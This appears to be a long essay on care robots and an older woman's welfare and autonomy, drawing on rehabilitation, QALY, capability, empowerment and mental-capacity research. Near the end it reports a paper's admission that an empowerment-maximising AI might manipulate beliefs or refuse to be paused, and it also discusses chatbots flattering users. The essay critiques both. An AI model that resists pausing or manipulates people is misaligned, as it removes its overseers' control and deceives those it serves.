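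The inefficiency cost is the cube root of the fraction of food left after the bite, so it is 0.79 if half the carrot is left and 0.5 if an eighth is left. When the team tried many weightings of the two costs in simulation, the most comfortable paths were the least efficient, and vice versa. They chose a weighting that kept both costs fairly low.

Six people then ate carrots from the robot. They ranked the combined method above both the comfort-only and efficiency-only methods, and it was the only one of the three that they ranked clearly above a standard fixed movement. A robot that maximised comfort alone often stopped where the carrot was hard to bite. People tended to pull back when the fork came from above, so the cone seems to reflect real discomfort.

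Because of pandemic restrictions and safety concerns, none of the six participants was disabled, and someone who cannot pull back might feel differently about a robot arm near her face. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) also points out that the definition covers only the approach to the mouth and ignores what happens inside. *WAFFLE* (2025), which presents a method of timing bites with wearable sensors, asked diners whether they had felt in control of the robot and whether it had let them hold a natural conversation, neither of which can be measured by distance from the face.

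### Pain now and comfort later

A robot that always reduced discomfort would be a bad physiotherapist, because people often have to exercise through pain for weeks to walk again after a hip fracture. Even a strict hedonist can recommend this, since hedonists count experiences over a whole life. Suppose an exercise programme lowers a patient's felt wellbeing by 2 points a day for 60 days, then raises it by 1 point a day because she can get about. She is 120 points down after 60 days and breaks even on day 180. A robot that judged the programme by how she felt during the first month would stop it, although she would be 185 points up after a year.

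For *What are frail older people prepared to endure to achieve improved mobility* (2013), Milte, Ratcliffe and colleagues asked 87 patients in Adelaide about this trade-off, usually about a week after hip surgery. Family members answered for ten who could not. In each interview, the respondent chose between pairs of imaginary rehabilitation programmes that differed in pain, daily effort, the risk of another fall and fracture, and how well the patient would walk at the end. The researchers then used a model of the same form as the noisy-choice formula to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a programme's appeal.

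Ending up in a wheelchair lowered a programme's score by 1.78, and walking independently with a stick raised it by 1.38. These were by far the two largest effects. Severe pain lowered the score by 0.40, but moderate pain was no more off-putting than mild pain. Suppose two programmes carry the same risk of falling. The first involves severe pain and two hours of exercise a day, and the patient ends up walking independently with a stick. The second involves mild pain and half an hour of exercise a day, and the patient ends up in a wheelchair. The first scores 0.49 and the second −1.11, so the model predicts that about 83% of patients would choose the first.

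To avoid severe pain, patients would on average have accepted a 22-percentage-point higher risk of falling and breaking another bone. A robot that always put safety before comfort would therefore go against their preferences. Their choices were hypothetical, and someone in the third week of a painful programme may choose differently, but 94% agreed that they would accept weeks of pain to walk again.

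### Lists of goods and the capability approach

A hedonist thinks walking is good for these patients because of how it makes them feel. Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people in their own right. Their lists differ, but they commonly include friendship, knowledge, achievement and health, and some also include pleasure and autonomy. A list theorist can easily explain why the woman whose friends mock her in secret has a worse life than she thinks, because she lacks real friendship.

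The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, focuses on what people are able to do and be. Sen distinguishes a person's functionings, the things she does or is, from her capabilities, the functionings that are really open to her. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, play, close relationships and control over one's surroundings.

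The distinction between functioning and capability matters for care robots. If the robot brings Mrs Lind her tea, she has the functioning of drinking it. She also has the capability to make it only if she could get to the kettle and use it if she wanted to. A neighbour who can make tea but lets the robot do it still has that capability. If both women stop walking to the kitchen for a year, both may lose the capability, and a robot that recorded only how many cups of tea they drank would not detect the loss.

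Railton's standard objection to all such theories is that what is good for a person must have some appeal for her. On this view, a weekly coffee morning would do Mrs Lind no good if she cares nothing for company. List theorists can answer that many goods on their lists already require her to care. She can't have a friendship with someone she takes no interest in, so taking her to a coffee morning against her will doesn't give her one. Some list theorists go further and hold that a good benefits a person only if she also enjoys or values it, which gives up part of the original theory.

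Health is the hardest case for this reply, because a person can have strong bones without caring about them. A list theorist can point to someone so deeply depressed that she no longer cares whether she eats. Food and treatment still seem good for her. A preference theorist will answer that she would want them if she were well, or that they serve things she will care about later. The case seems to favour the list theory, but it shows only that something can sometimes benefit a person who is indifferent to it. It doesn't justify a robot arranging coffee mornings for someone who has thought about it and prefers her own company. The capability approach avoids much of this difficulty because the robot's task is to keep options open, and Mrs Lind can leave them unused.

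Health economists have turned this idea into ICECAP-O, a questionnaire for older people. It covers love and friendship, thinking about the future without concern, doing things that make one feel valued, enjoyment, and independence. For each, the person picks one of four levels according to how much of it she can have, and the answers give a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). There are many similar questionnaires. *A systematic review of instruments for measuring outcomes in economic evaluation* lists a study of 239 older Italians living alone. Depression and the lack of a caregiver, neither of which a fall sensor would detect, helped to identify those at risk of a poor quality of life. ICECAP-O is too coarse to judge one cup of tea, but if Mrs Lind filled it in every few months, it might show that her robot was making her feel useless while it kept her safe.

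### Turning health into numbers

Health has the best-developed arithmetic of any item on the list. Health economists give each state of health a value, or utility, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. They multiply this value by the number of years a person spends in that state to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, as *Economic evaluation of a group-based exercise program for falls prevention* explains. Four years at 0.5 make 2 QALYs, the same as two years in full health.

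One way to find the utilities is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to compare living for t years in a described state of poor health and then dying with living a shorter life of x years in full health. The interviewer varies x until the person finds the two equally good, and the utility is x/t. If a woman thinks four healthy years are as good as ten years with a painful hip, the utility of life with the painful hip is 4/10, or 0.4. So although QALYs count health, the size of each loss comes from people's preferences, usually averaged over many people.

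Salkeld, Cameron and colleagues (2000), in *Quality of life related to fear of falling and hip fracture*, used this method with women in Sydney who were 75 or older, lived at home and were at high risk of breaking a hip. They recruited the women through a trial of hip protectors and also interviewed some who had refused to join it. They completed 203 interviews and excluded nine for inconsistent answers, leaving 194 women. Women under 85 traded off against ten years of life, and those 85 or older against five.

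The interviewers described four imaginary women. Anne is in full health. Mary has had a bad fall without breaking anything, still looks after herself, and is now afraid of falling. Jean has broken her hip and gone home, where she walks with a stick and needs help with shopping and housework. Elizabeth has broken her hip and moved to a nursing home, where she needs help to wash and dress.

| | What happened | Average utility | QALYs over ten years |
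|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | Full health | 1 | 10 |
| Mary | A fall, no fracture, lasting fear | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| Jean | Hip fracture, back at home | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| Elizabeth | Hip fracture, nursing home | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Eighty per cent of the women said they would rather be dead than live as Elizabeth does. Thirty-six women repeated the interview three weeks later and gave fairly similar answers. Women who had already broken a hip gave the same values as those who had not.

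A robot that counted only physical injuries would misjudge these cases badly. Mary has no lasting injury, but on these figures her fear reduces the value of her life by a third. The robot would score Jean and Elizabeth alike because both have broken a hip, but the women in Sydney thought that Elizabeth had lost most of what Jean still had. Salkeld and colleagues put the difference down mainly to the loss of independence, dignity and possessions that comes with leaving home. Some ways of preventing falls therefore cause some of the same harm as falls. A robot that warned Mrs Lind about falling every time she stood up could make her as frightened as Mary without her ever falling. One that did everything for her could leave her as dependent as Elizabeth, even though she still lived at home.

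The exact figures should be treated with some caution. Elizabeth is also less mobile than Jean, and her leg aches at night, so the nursing home doesn't explain the whole gap between their scores. All the women lived in their own homes, and people often adapt to a disability or a move better than they expected to, so the women may have rated these states too low. Their ratings also varied widely. Half the women gave Mary's state 0.85 or more, while a quarter gave it 0.35 or less. *Fear of Falling among Older Patients Admitted to Hospital after Falls*, which used a different method, found a smaller effect of fear. Among its 405 patients in Vietnam, those who feared falling scored 0.15 lower on a health questionnaire than those who did not. Even so, fear reduced quality of life in both studies, and counting only fractures would miss that effect.

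A robot has one advantage over a health service here because it doesn't have to use an average. It could ask Mrs Lind at a quiet time how she feels about falling, needing help and leaving her home.

### Training AI systems for long-term wellbeing

Two groups of researchers have recently proposed that developers train AI systems to serve people's wellbeing directly. Both write mainly about language models, the programs behind chatbots, but a talking robot that urges someone to exercise raises the same questions.

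Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that developers usually train these models by having people compare answers, then rewarding the kind they prefer. This works when the user can judge an answer on the spot, but less well for advice about how to live, because what people like to hear may not help them. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is pleasant to hear each time, but over several weeks it can keep the user from facing the truth.

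They want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that developers train and test for long-term wellbeing. This mode would aim for results such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Like the hip-fracture patients, they accept that discomfort can be part of a good result, as in childbirth or hard gym training. The user would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her.

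The difficulty is that effects on wellbeing appear late. If Mrs Lind feels more confident in March, it is hard to say which of the robot's thousand prompts since January helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to measure these effects, some needing more resources than others. The least demanding is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone to tolerate uncertainty. A more demanding method is to train a second model to predict from the early part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding is to follow people up for days or weeks and compare whole conversations by their results, using measures that include established questionnaires on life satisfaction. They argue for building such a mode, but no trial has yet shown that it would make anyone's life better.

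*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The paper, by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, says that work on AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and that a system can be harmless without doing anyone much good. In the research it draws on, flourishing includes health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. This is close to an objective list, although the paper allows its contents to differ between cultures and individuals.

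Both groups recognise that this could become paternalistic. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system might contain hidden assumptions about the good life and push users towards a narrow set of values while presenting this as kindness. They distinguish guidance that a user has agreed to and that serves her own larger goals from goals that someone else sets for her. They also think users who just want a system that follows instructions should be able to have one. Anderson and colleagues rely on similar protections. The user chooses the mode, the assistant briefly explains any disagreement, and she can overrule it or switch the mode off. They admit that some paternalism remains, because default settings and mode names can also steer people, and they want outsiders to check those as well.

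These protections are easier to provide in a chatbot than in a robot. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's advice can close the window. If a robot in coach mode is holding Mrs Lind's arm, she can overrule it only if it lets go when she tells it to. She would also need to be able to choose coach mode for her afternoon exercises without having it on at midnight.

### What each measure favours for Mrs Lind

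If a robot judges what is best by how a person feels, its choice depends on how long it measures. Suppose Mrs Lind's comfort is 7 out of 10 during the ten minutes in which the robot fetches her tea, and 5 during the next hour, when she is a little bored. If she makes the tea herself, her comfort is 4 during the ten-minute walk and 6 for the hour afterwards, because she is pleased with herself. A robot that stopped measuring when the tea arrived would always fetch it, because 7 is higher than 4. Over all seven ten-minute periods, however, making it herself scores higher, with a total of 40 against 37.

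| Measure | Option it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort until the tea arrives | Fetch the tea | She stays warm and seated |
| Felt wellbeing over months | Let her walk, with or without the arm | She enjoys making her own tea and keeps the strength to do it |
| Physical injuries tonight | Fetch the tea, if the robot can carry it without spilling | She does not walk |
| QALYs | Probably walk beside her | She is less likely to break a hip, and less likely to become fearful or dependent |
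| Capabilities | Let her walk, with the arm if she wants it | She remains able to make tea |
| Long-term wellbeing, in a mode she has chosen | Offer the arm, give a reason, and accept a refusal | The robot can challenge her, but she can overrule it |

The second row changes if she finds the walk a nuisance. The fourth depends on how likely she is to fall, which none of these measures estimates. Fetching the tea for her scores better only on the two measures that cover just tonight. Those two are also the easiest to build into a robot, because it can detect a fall or ask about comfort within minutes, but it may need months to find out whether she has become frightened or lost the strength to reach the kitchen.

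## Respecting and measuring autonomy

By most measures that cover the months ahead, it is better to let Mrs Lind make her own tea, but it might not be if she were very likely to fall. Suppose stopping her would leave her better off, even after counting her annoyance and the strength she would lose by sitting. Whether the robot should then stop her depends on why her autonomy matters.

### Three roles for autonomy

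Autonomy may be part of welfare, in which case running her own life is good for Mrs Lind in itself, as friendship is according to many objective-list theories of welfare. It may be a means to welfare, because people usually know their own needs best and do better when they decide for themselves. Or it may limit what anyone is allowed to do for her good, in which case her decision should be respected even if it is bad for her.

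These roles usually support the same action, so telling them apart requires an unusual case. Suppose the robot falsely tells Mrs Lind that the kettle is broken and brings her tea from a flask. She believes the robot, stays contentedly in her chair and never learns the truth. Avoiding the walk is worth 5 points to her.

If autonomy is only a means, the robot should tell the lie, because the results are better. If autonomy is part of her welfare, the robot has to subtract something for taking the decision away from her, even though she doesn't notice. The lie otherwise gains her 5 points, so subtracting 3 still leaves her 2 points better off, but subtracting 6 leaves her worse off. If autonomy is a limit, the lie is wrong whether it gains her 5 points or 50, because the decision was hers.

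Someone who sees autonomy only as a means can still want a strong rule against interfering, since robots will often misjudge what is good for people. But this defence is weakest when the robot has good evidence that the person is making a mistake. If autonomy is only part of welfare, the robot could overrule her tonight to give her more control over her life next year, and many people would think she is entitled to refuse. Treating autonomy as a limit on what the robot may do explains why she may refuse, although defenders of this view still have to say whether the limit can ever be overridden. Autonomy could also have all three roles, in which case the limit would determine whether the robot may overrule her, and the other two would help it decide what to offer.

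### Sorell and Draper's framework

*Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) treats autonomy as close to a limit on what a robot may do. Sorell and Draper wrote it for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot to fetch things, give reminders and notice falls at home. The robot was meant for people like Mrs Lind, who live alone and have lost some physical ability but can make their own decisions. The paper's framework, which researchers later put to focus groups of older people and carers, contains six values.

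| Value | Definition | In Mrs Lind's home |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Being able to set goals in life and choose the means | She decides to make tea, and how |
| Independence | Being able to carry out her goals without other people's permission, help or material resources | She gets to the kitchen by herself |
| Enablement | Having the means of realising her goals and choices, or access to them | She has a clear hallway and a kettle she can lift |
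| Safety | Being able readily to avoid pain or harm | She can keep herself from falling or being scalded |
| Privacy | Being able to pursue her goals and carry out her choices unobserved | Nobody gets a report of her walk |
| Social connectedness | Having regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers she chooses to meet | She can ring her daughter |

Most able-bodied adults take these values for granted, and Sorell and Draper extend them to later life unless there is a reason not to. To justify treating an older person differently, someone would have to show that age makes her less able to lead her own life. Slowness and forgetfulness don't show this, because a forgetful young man who has lost his mobility in an accident still makes his own decisions. Dependence doesn't show it either, because a middle-aged man can rely on his daughter for meals and laundry and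 still choose a partner she dislikes. So unless an older person's thinking is impaired, she has the same right as other adults to make her own mistakes and take the consequences.

They apply this even to emergencies. If Mrs Lind slips, sits on the floor for a minute and thinks she can get up, she may be the one who should decide whether she needs rescuing. An alarm she presses herself respects her autonomy better than a sensor that summons help automatically. But they accept that a robot should sometimes report a fall against the person's wishes.

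When the values conflict, autonomy should normally take priority, even over safety. In one example, someone would rather be bruised for a week than stay seated or use a walker. People usually let a middle-aged adult make that choice, so the robot shouldn't interfere. Its owner should be able to switch its reminders about the walker off and on again. Mrs Lind could therefore silence the reminder before she set off for the kitchen. Privacy also supports autonomy, because it lets her discover her own limits without being watched. If a sensor detects a flood, the robot may shut off the water, but it should then ask her, not an outsider, what to do next.

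Enablement is harder to reconcile with autonomy. Sorell and Draper think a robot might refuse to do things that its owner could reasonably do for herself, and suggest that whether it should may depend on what she agreed to when it arrived. On this view, a robot might decline to fetch tea for Mrs Lind's neighbour, who can make it but would rather not. Yet the neighbour has set a goal and chosen a means to it, which is how Sorell and Draper define autonomy. Her earlier agreement would justify the refusal only if she could withdraw from it.

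### Where minor harm becomes major

Preventing major harm takes priority over respecting autonomy. For example, Sharkey and Sharkey ask what a lifting robot should do if its owner tells it to drop her off a high balcony. Sorell and Draper think it should refuse, even if she has thought the request through, because the robot could not normally tell that she had. They add that a human helper who respected autonomy would also refuse, because death ends autonomy.

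This example is less useful for Mrs Lind's case than it looks. The robot on the balcony would itself cause the death if it complied, and it only has to refuse to drop the person, which is very different from holding Mrs Lind in a chair. The balcony case also depends partly on doubt about whether the request is autonomous, and Mrs Lind's wish for tea raises no such doubt.

Most real cases are more serious than the bruise and less serious than the balcony. Sorell and Draper say that autonomy may still win when the harm is more than minor but tolerable and survivable. A sprained wrist would probably count as tolerable. A broken hip is survivable, but the women interviewed in Sydney rated life after one very low, even if they could return home. If those women are a guide, major harm begins at about a broken hip. Since a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, the same stumble could cause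 major harm to Mrs Lind but not to her son. Sorell and Draper still want the threshold for overriding autonomy to be high, because a very cautious robot could leave an older person with no autonomy.

The line also depends on whether the robot considers the worst possible result or the likely one. Almost any walk by an unsteady woman of 84 could end in a broken hip, so judging by the worst result would bring all those walks under the exception. Sorell and Draper can't intend this, because they would let someone get up without a walker. If the robot should judge by the likely result, it should treat Mrs Lind's walk like the case of the bruise, but they don't say how unlikely a major harm has to be before the robot may ignore it.

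Their own argument for equal treatment also gives a reason to doubt the exception. Younger adults ride motorcycles and climb mountains, and nobody physically restrains them to prevent major harm. If the same norms apply to Mrs Lind, she may risk a broken hip for something she cares about. The exception is easier to defend when serious harm is nearly certain and she may not know about it, such as when the hallway is on fire. In that case, a warning would usually be enough.

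### Relational autonomy

Sorell and Draper consider the objection that their framework is too individualistic. Defenders of relational autonomy hold that people develop and keep the ability to make their own choices through their relationships with others. Suppose Mrs Lind refuses the robot's arm because her son once mocked her for needing help, or because she fears that her daughter will move her to a nursing home if she accepts it. Nobody is interfering with her tonight, and on an individual view the refusal is simply her decision, but on the relational view it may be less autonomous than it looks.

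Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, wants designers to take a relational perspective and consider carers' autonomy as well. A carer in a Suzhou nursing home told Li about a toileting robot that made residents lie still in a particular position and rubbed their skin. It worked so badly that the carers did the job themselves. A designer who looked only at the residents would have missed the robot's effect on the carers' work.

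Some people go further and conclude that an older person's autonomy should count for less the more her carers have to give up. If Mrs Lind breaks her hip, for example, her daughter may have to stop working for months. Sorell and Draper are not convinced that older people who make their own decisions necessarily overburden their carers. Their framework covers people with only moderate disabilities, and it puts the burden of proof on carers who want a veto.

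Even if relationships affect whether a choice is really Mrs Lind's own, it doesn't follow that her daughter's interests should limit that choice. The daughter's lost income may be a good reason for Mrs Lind to take the arm, but the reason is fairness to the daughter, and a robot that acted on it should not pretend to be acting for Mrs Lind's own good. A family could also misuse the claim about relationships by dismissing any inconvenient refusal as the product of a bad one. It seems safest to let the relational view influence what the robot does before the decision. For example, it could offer one afternoon to help Mrs Lind and her daughter talk about what would happen if Mrs Lind needed more care.

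### Matching help to need

Some researchers have tried to turn autonomy into a number that a robot can calculate. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018), in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy*, propose this formula:

autonomy = (c − |need − assistance|) / c

Need is the robot's estimate of how much help the person requires, based on her progress on a task, how long she has been stuck, how much help she needed recently, and signs such as a request or a confused look. Assistance is how much help the robot gives, on a scale that occupational therapists use, from verbal support at level 1 to complete assistance at level 9. The constant c is the largest possible gap between need and assistance. The score is 1 when assistance matches need and falls when the robot gives too much or too little help.

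In their example, a person is sorting pills into a weekly grid and misplaces one. The robot estimates a need of 2 and says there may be a mistake. If she hesitates and looks at it, the robot raises its estimate to 3 and suggests moving the blue pill out of the Tuesday slot. The help matches the need both times, so the score stays at 1. If the robot had said nothing, she might have noticed the mistake on her own. If it had told her only that there was a mistake, and she could not find or fix it, she might have felt lost.

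For Mrs Lind's walk, suppose her need is 4, and let level 0 stand for no help, so that c is 9.

| Option | Assistance | Gap from her need | Autonomy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let her walk alone | 0 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Walk beside her, holding her arm | 6 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Fetch the tea | 9 | 5 | 0.44 |

By this formula, the robot should therefore hold her arm. The score would be the same if she had just told it to let go, because the formula doesn't include what she has decided. If she asked the robot to fetch the tea because she was saving her strength for the morning, her choice would get the lowest score of the three.

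The formula also can't detect a slow decline. If the robot helped so much that Mrs Lind grew weaker, her need might rise from 4 to 9 over a year. If the robot raised its help to match, it would score a perfect 1 throughout, even as she lost the ability to walk to the kitchen. The formula is better understood as a measure of how well help matches need, and it suits a therapy session in which the person has already agreed to the task. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen call it a first step and report no test of it. Their printed rule for choosing an action also leaves out the vertical bars, so a programmer who copied it literally would build a robot that always gave as much help as it could.

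### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use it to train assistants that do not know what the person wants. In simplified notation:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is a sequence of actions the person could take, and S′ is the situation they lead to. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. When every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations she can reach. If Mrs Lind can reach four rooms, she has 2 bits of empowerment, and if the robot clears the way to four more, she has 3. A lift that took her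 to a random floor whatever button she pressed would add nothing, because the button would not affect where she ended up.

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C, but a robot that tries to guess her goal might open only B. A robot that increases her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C, would not increase her empowerment. They also describe a blocked hallway, where a robot can carry someone past the obstacles, which makes her passive, or move them so that she can walk. A robot that increases her empowerment would move them. In Mrs Lind's hallway, that would mean taking up the rug and switching on the light.

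In one simulation, a simulated person stood at the centre of a grid, surrounded by heavy blocks that an assistant could move. When the assistant had to guess between two goals, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the assistant's list, the person reached it in only 55% of trials. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside it, giving the assistant no further clues. An assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time, although the person took 4.8 steps. So helping Mrs Lind get tea is quicker if the robot knows she wants it, but keeping her way clear is safer when the robot may be wrong about what she wants.

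Du and colleagues also tested a rough version of the measure with 20 people aged 21 to 49, who played a difficult spacecraft-landing game with a computer copilot. They landed successfully in 33% of games when the copilot's reward included empowerment, and in 17% when it did not. The copilot steadied the craft, which took away some of the players' control over the side thrusters. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft has more options left than one that has landed, just as Mrs Lind would have more options left if she did not set off for the kitchen.

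People's satisfaction with an assistant is not a reliable guide to their autonomy either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's long-term empowerment.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that helps people write computer programs. The model learns to complete the predictable stretches and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. This suits programmers, who are mostly glad to be rid of routine work. Making tea is routine and predictable too, but Mrs Lind may still want to do it herself.

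### Options nobody wants

The main objection to empowerment is that it counts options a person doesn't care about. Suppose the four extra rooms that would give Mrs Lind 3 bits are storerooms she never enters. In the same time, the robot could instead clear the way to the kitchen. She could then reach five rooms rather than four, and her empowerment would rise from 2 bits to about 2.3. A robot that maximizes empowerment would open up the storerooms, and she still couldn't get to the kitchen to make tea.

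Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, partly avoid this by measuring "effective empowerment", the influence a person's actions have given how she actually behaves. If she never goes near the storerooms, they add little to this measure. In simulated kitchens, assistants trained this way helped artificial cooks more than assistants trained with Du and colleagues' method did, but the experiments involved no real people. Another drawback is that if a care-home resident has given up asking for the garden and no longer goes there, her present behaviour would give the robot little reason to make it accessible.

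They prove that, under certain assumptions, more effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for a person's average success across her possible aims. One assumption is that those aims are spread evenly over every situation she could be in, but Mrs Lind's are not. They also point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

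Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals instead of situations. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that she would attain it, given her habits and mistakes, and reduce that value if it would take a long time. They square these values, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can attain four goals for certain has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, while someone with an even chance at each of eight goals has log₂(8 × 0.25), or 1 bit. Squaring therefore gives more weight to a few reliable options than to many doubtful ones, which seems right for an unsteady woman. But they deliberately treat all possible goals alike, so reaching a storeroom still counts as much as reaching the kettle.

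A designer could give more weight to the goals Mrs Lind cares about, but the robot would then have to learn her preferences, which these methods are meant to avoid. Keeping options she doesn't want now can still be useful, since she may change her mind or the robot may have misunderstood her. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a system should put more weight on preserving a person's options as it becomes less certain of her preferences. It would also have to consider how its help affects what she believes and wants. Using empowerment this way seems better than making it the robot's only aim. If Mrs Lind has clearly said that she wants tea, the robot can help with that before it deals with the storerooms.

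An assistant that increases one person's control may also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to simulated grids. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Sometimes the assistant stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Training it to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment often helped the bystander, but the user did less well. If Mrs Lind's sister came to stay, a robot that kept the hallway ready for Mrs Lind might be in her sister's way all day.

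Even a perfect measure of empowerment would not make autonomy a limit on what a robot may do. A broken hip would close off so many options that a robot maximising Mrs Lind's empowerment over the next year might hold her in her chair tonight to prevent a fall. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) accepts that a system using such measures might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused when this would increase their combined power. The paper leaves open whether that would be undesirable. It surely would be in Mrs Lind's hallway, because a robot that keeps hold of her arm after she tells it to let go has overruled her, however many options it saves.

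## When the person's capacity to decide is in doubt

Overruling Mrs Lind is hard to defend while she understands what she is deciding. Suppose she develops mild dementia and her judgement varies by the hour. In the morning she can describe her last stumble and explain why she dislikes the frame. Late in the evening she is often just as clear, but on some nights she insists that she has never been unsteady, or sets off to make tea for her husband, who died nine years ago. On those nights she may lack decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. The robot then has to act without knowing whether her "no" is a decision it must respect.

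### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force, but only long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, she must let him. A hard paternalist thinks it can sometimes be right to stop him even then.

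In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) defines soft paternalism as allowing interference only with choices that are not substantially voluntary. In *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope (2002) defends restricting some choices that are substantially autonomous. If Mrs Lind has taken out her hearing aids and the hall floor is wet, a soft paternalist would let the robot block her way while it points at the puddle, but would require it to move once she has seen the puddle and decided to walk round it.

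As Arneson describes it, the argument for paternalism is that there is no reason not to protect people from themselves when we can. Someone who breaks her hip getting a cup of tea loses a great deal for very little, and may later wish someone had stopped her. Opponents reply that a policy of interfering does more harm than good in the long run, or that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its results.

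Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill, one from results and one from the value of free choice, and thinks neither rules it out altogether. The argument from results creates only a presumption against paternalism, which good evidence that the person is mistaken can defeat. The argument from free choice also allows some paternalism, because sensible people might agree in advance to limits on their own future choices. Dworkin compares such an agreement to insurance against dangerous decisions that they could not undo.

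Soft paternalism looks like the better standard for a robot. A robot that overruled capable adults would have to judge their welfare better than they do, and no available measure of welfare is reliable enough for that. But soft paternalism can turn into hard paternalism without anyone noticing. If a designer sets a very high standard for what counts as a voluntary choice, almost any risky choice will fail it. Even when a choice is involuntary, that doesn't justify every kind of interference. When Mrs Lind gets up to make tea for her dead husband, keeping her in her chair might distress her badly, and she might only need an arm to steady her.

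### The dignity of risk

In 1972 the American writer Robert Perske argued that carers who shield people with intellectual disabilities from every danger also take away much of ordinary life, and the respect that goes with it. He called what these people lose "the dignity of risk", and the phrase is now also used in the care of older people. The idea covers more than autonomy, because someone who can't weigh a decision can still feel proud of carrying her own cup, or humiliated when a robot takes it from her.

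The English judge James Munby made a similar point in 2007, when he asked what good it does to make a vulnerable person safer if it merely makes her miserable. Respect for her dignity is a reason to let her take risks that come with something she values, such as making the tea, but it doesn't justify leaving a puddle she hasn't seen and could slip on.

### Testing capacity under English law

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, sets out a procedure for much of this. Mrs Lind is presumed to have capacity unless someone establishes, on the balance of probabilities, that she lacks it. This means showing that she more likely than not lacks capacity, and a diagnosis of dementia isn't enough to show that.

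Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her decide. The government's explanatory notes to the Act mention making sure she is comfortable, or involving an expert who can help her express her views. A robot could take simpler steps, such as turning on the light, switching off the television, passing her glasses and speaking in short sentences.

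Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person cannot make a decision if she is unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. She counts as understanding the information if she can follow an explanation in simple language, and she needs to remember the information only long enough to decide. She lacks capacity only if her inability results from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain.

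Suppose the robot tells Mrs Lind that she is unsteady, that she could fall, and that it can take her arm. If she answers, "I might go over, but I'll keep hold of the rail," she seems able to decide, even if she has forgotten the conversation by breakfast. If she can't take in that she might fall, she probably isn't able to, because she isn't using the information. Her capacity is harder to judge if she is walking because she wants tea for her husband and doesn't know he is dead. She may understand the risk of the walk, but if she knew he was dead, she might not want to walk at all.

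The result of a capacity assessment applies only to one decision at one time. Compassion in Dying's *Making decisions in someone's best interests* gives the example of a person with advanced dementia who can decide what to eat that day but not whether to refuse resuscitation. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* adds that a loss of capacity can be temporary. A robot therefore should not store "lacks capacity" as a general or permanent fact about Mrs Lind.

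The Act also forbids treating someone as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. A robot could easily break this rule by accident. If its makers trained it on records in which carers had often marked residents as confused when they refused help, it would learn to treat refusal as a sign of confusion, and would then treat Mrs Lind as unable to decide whenever she refused its help.

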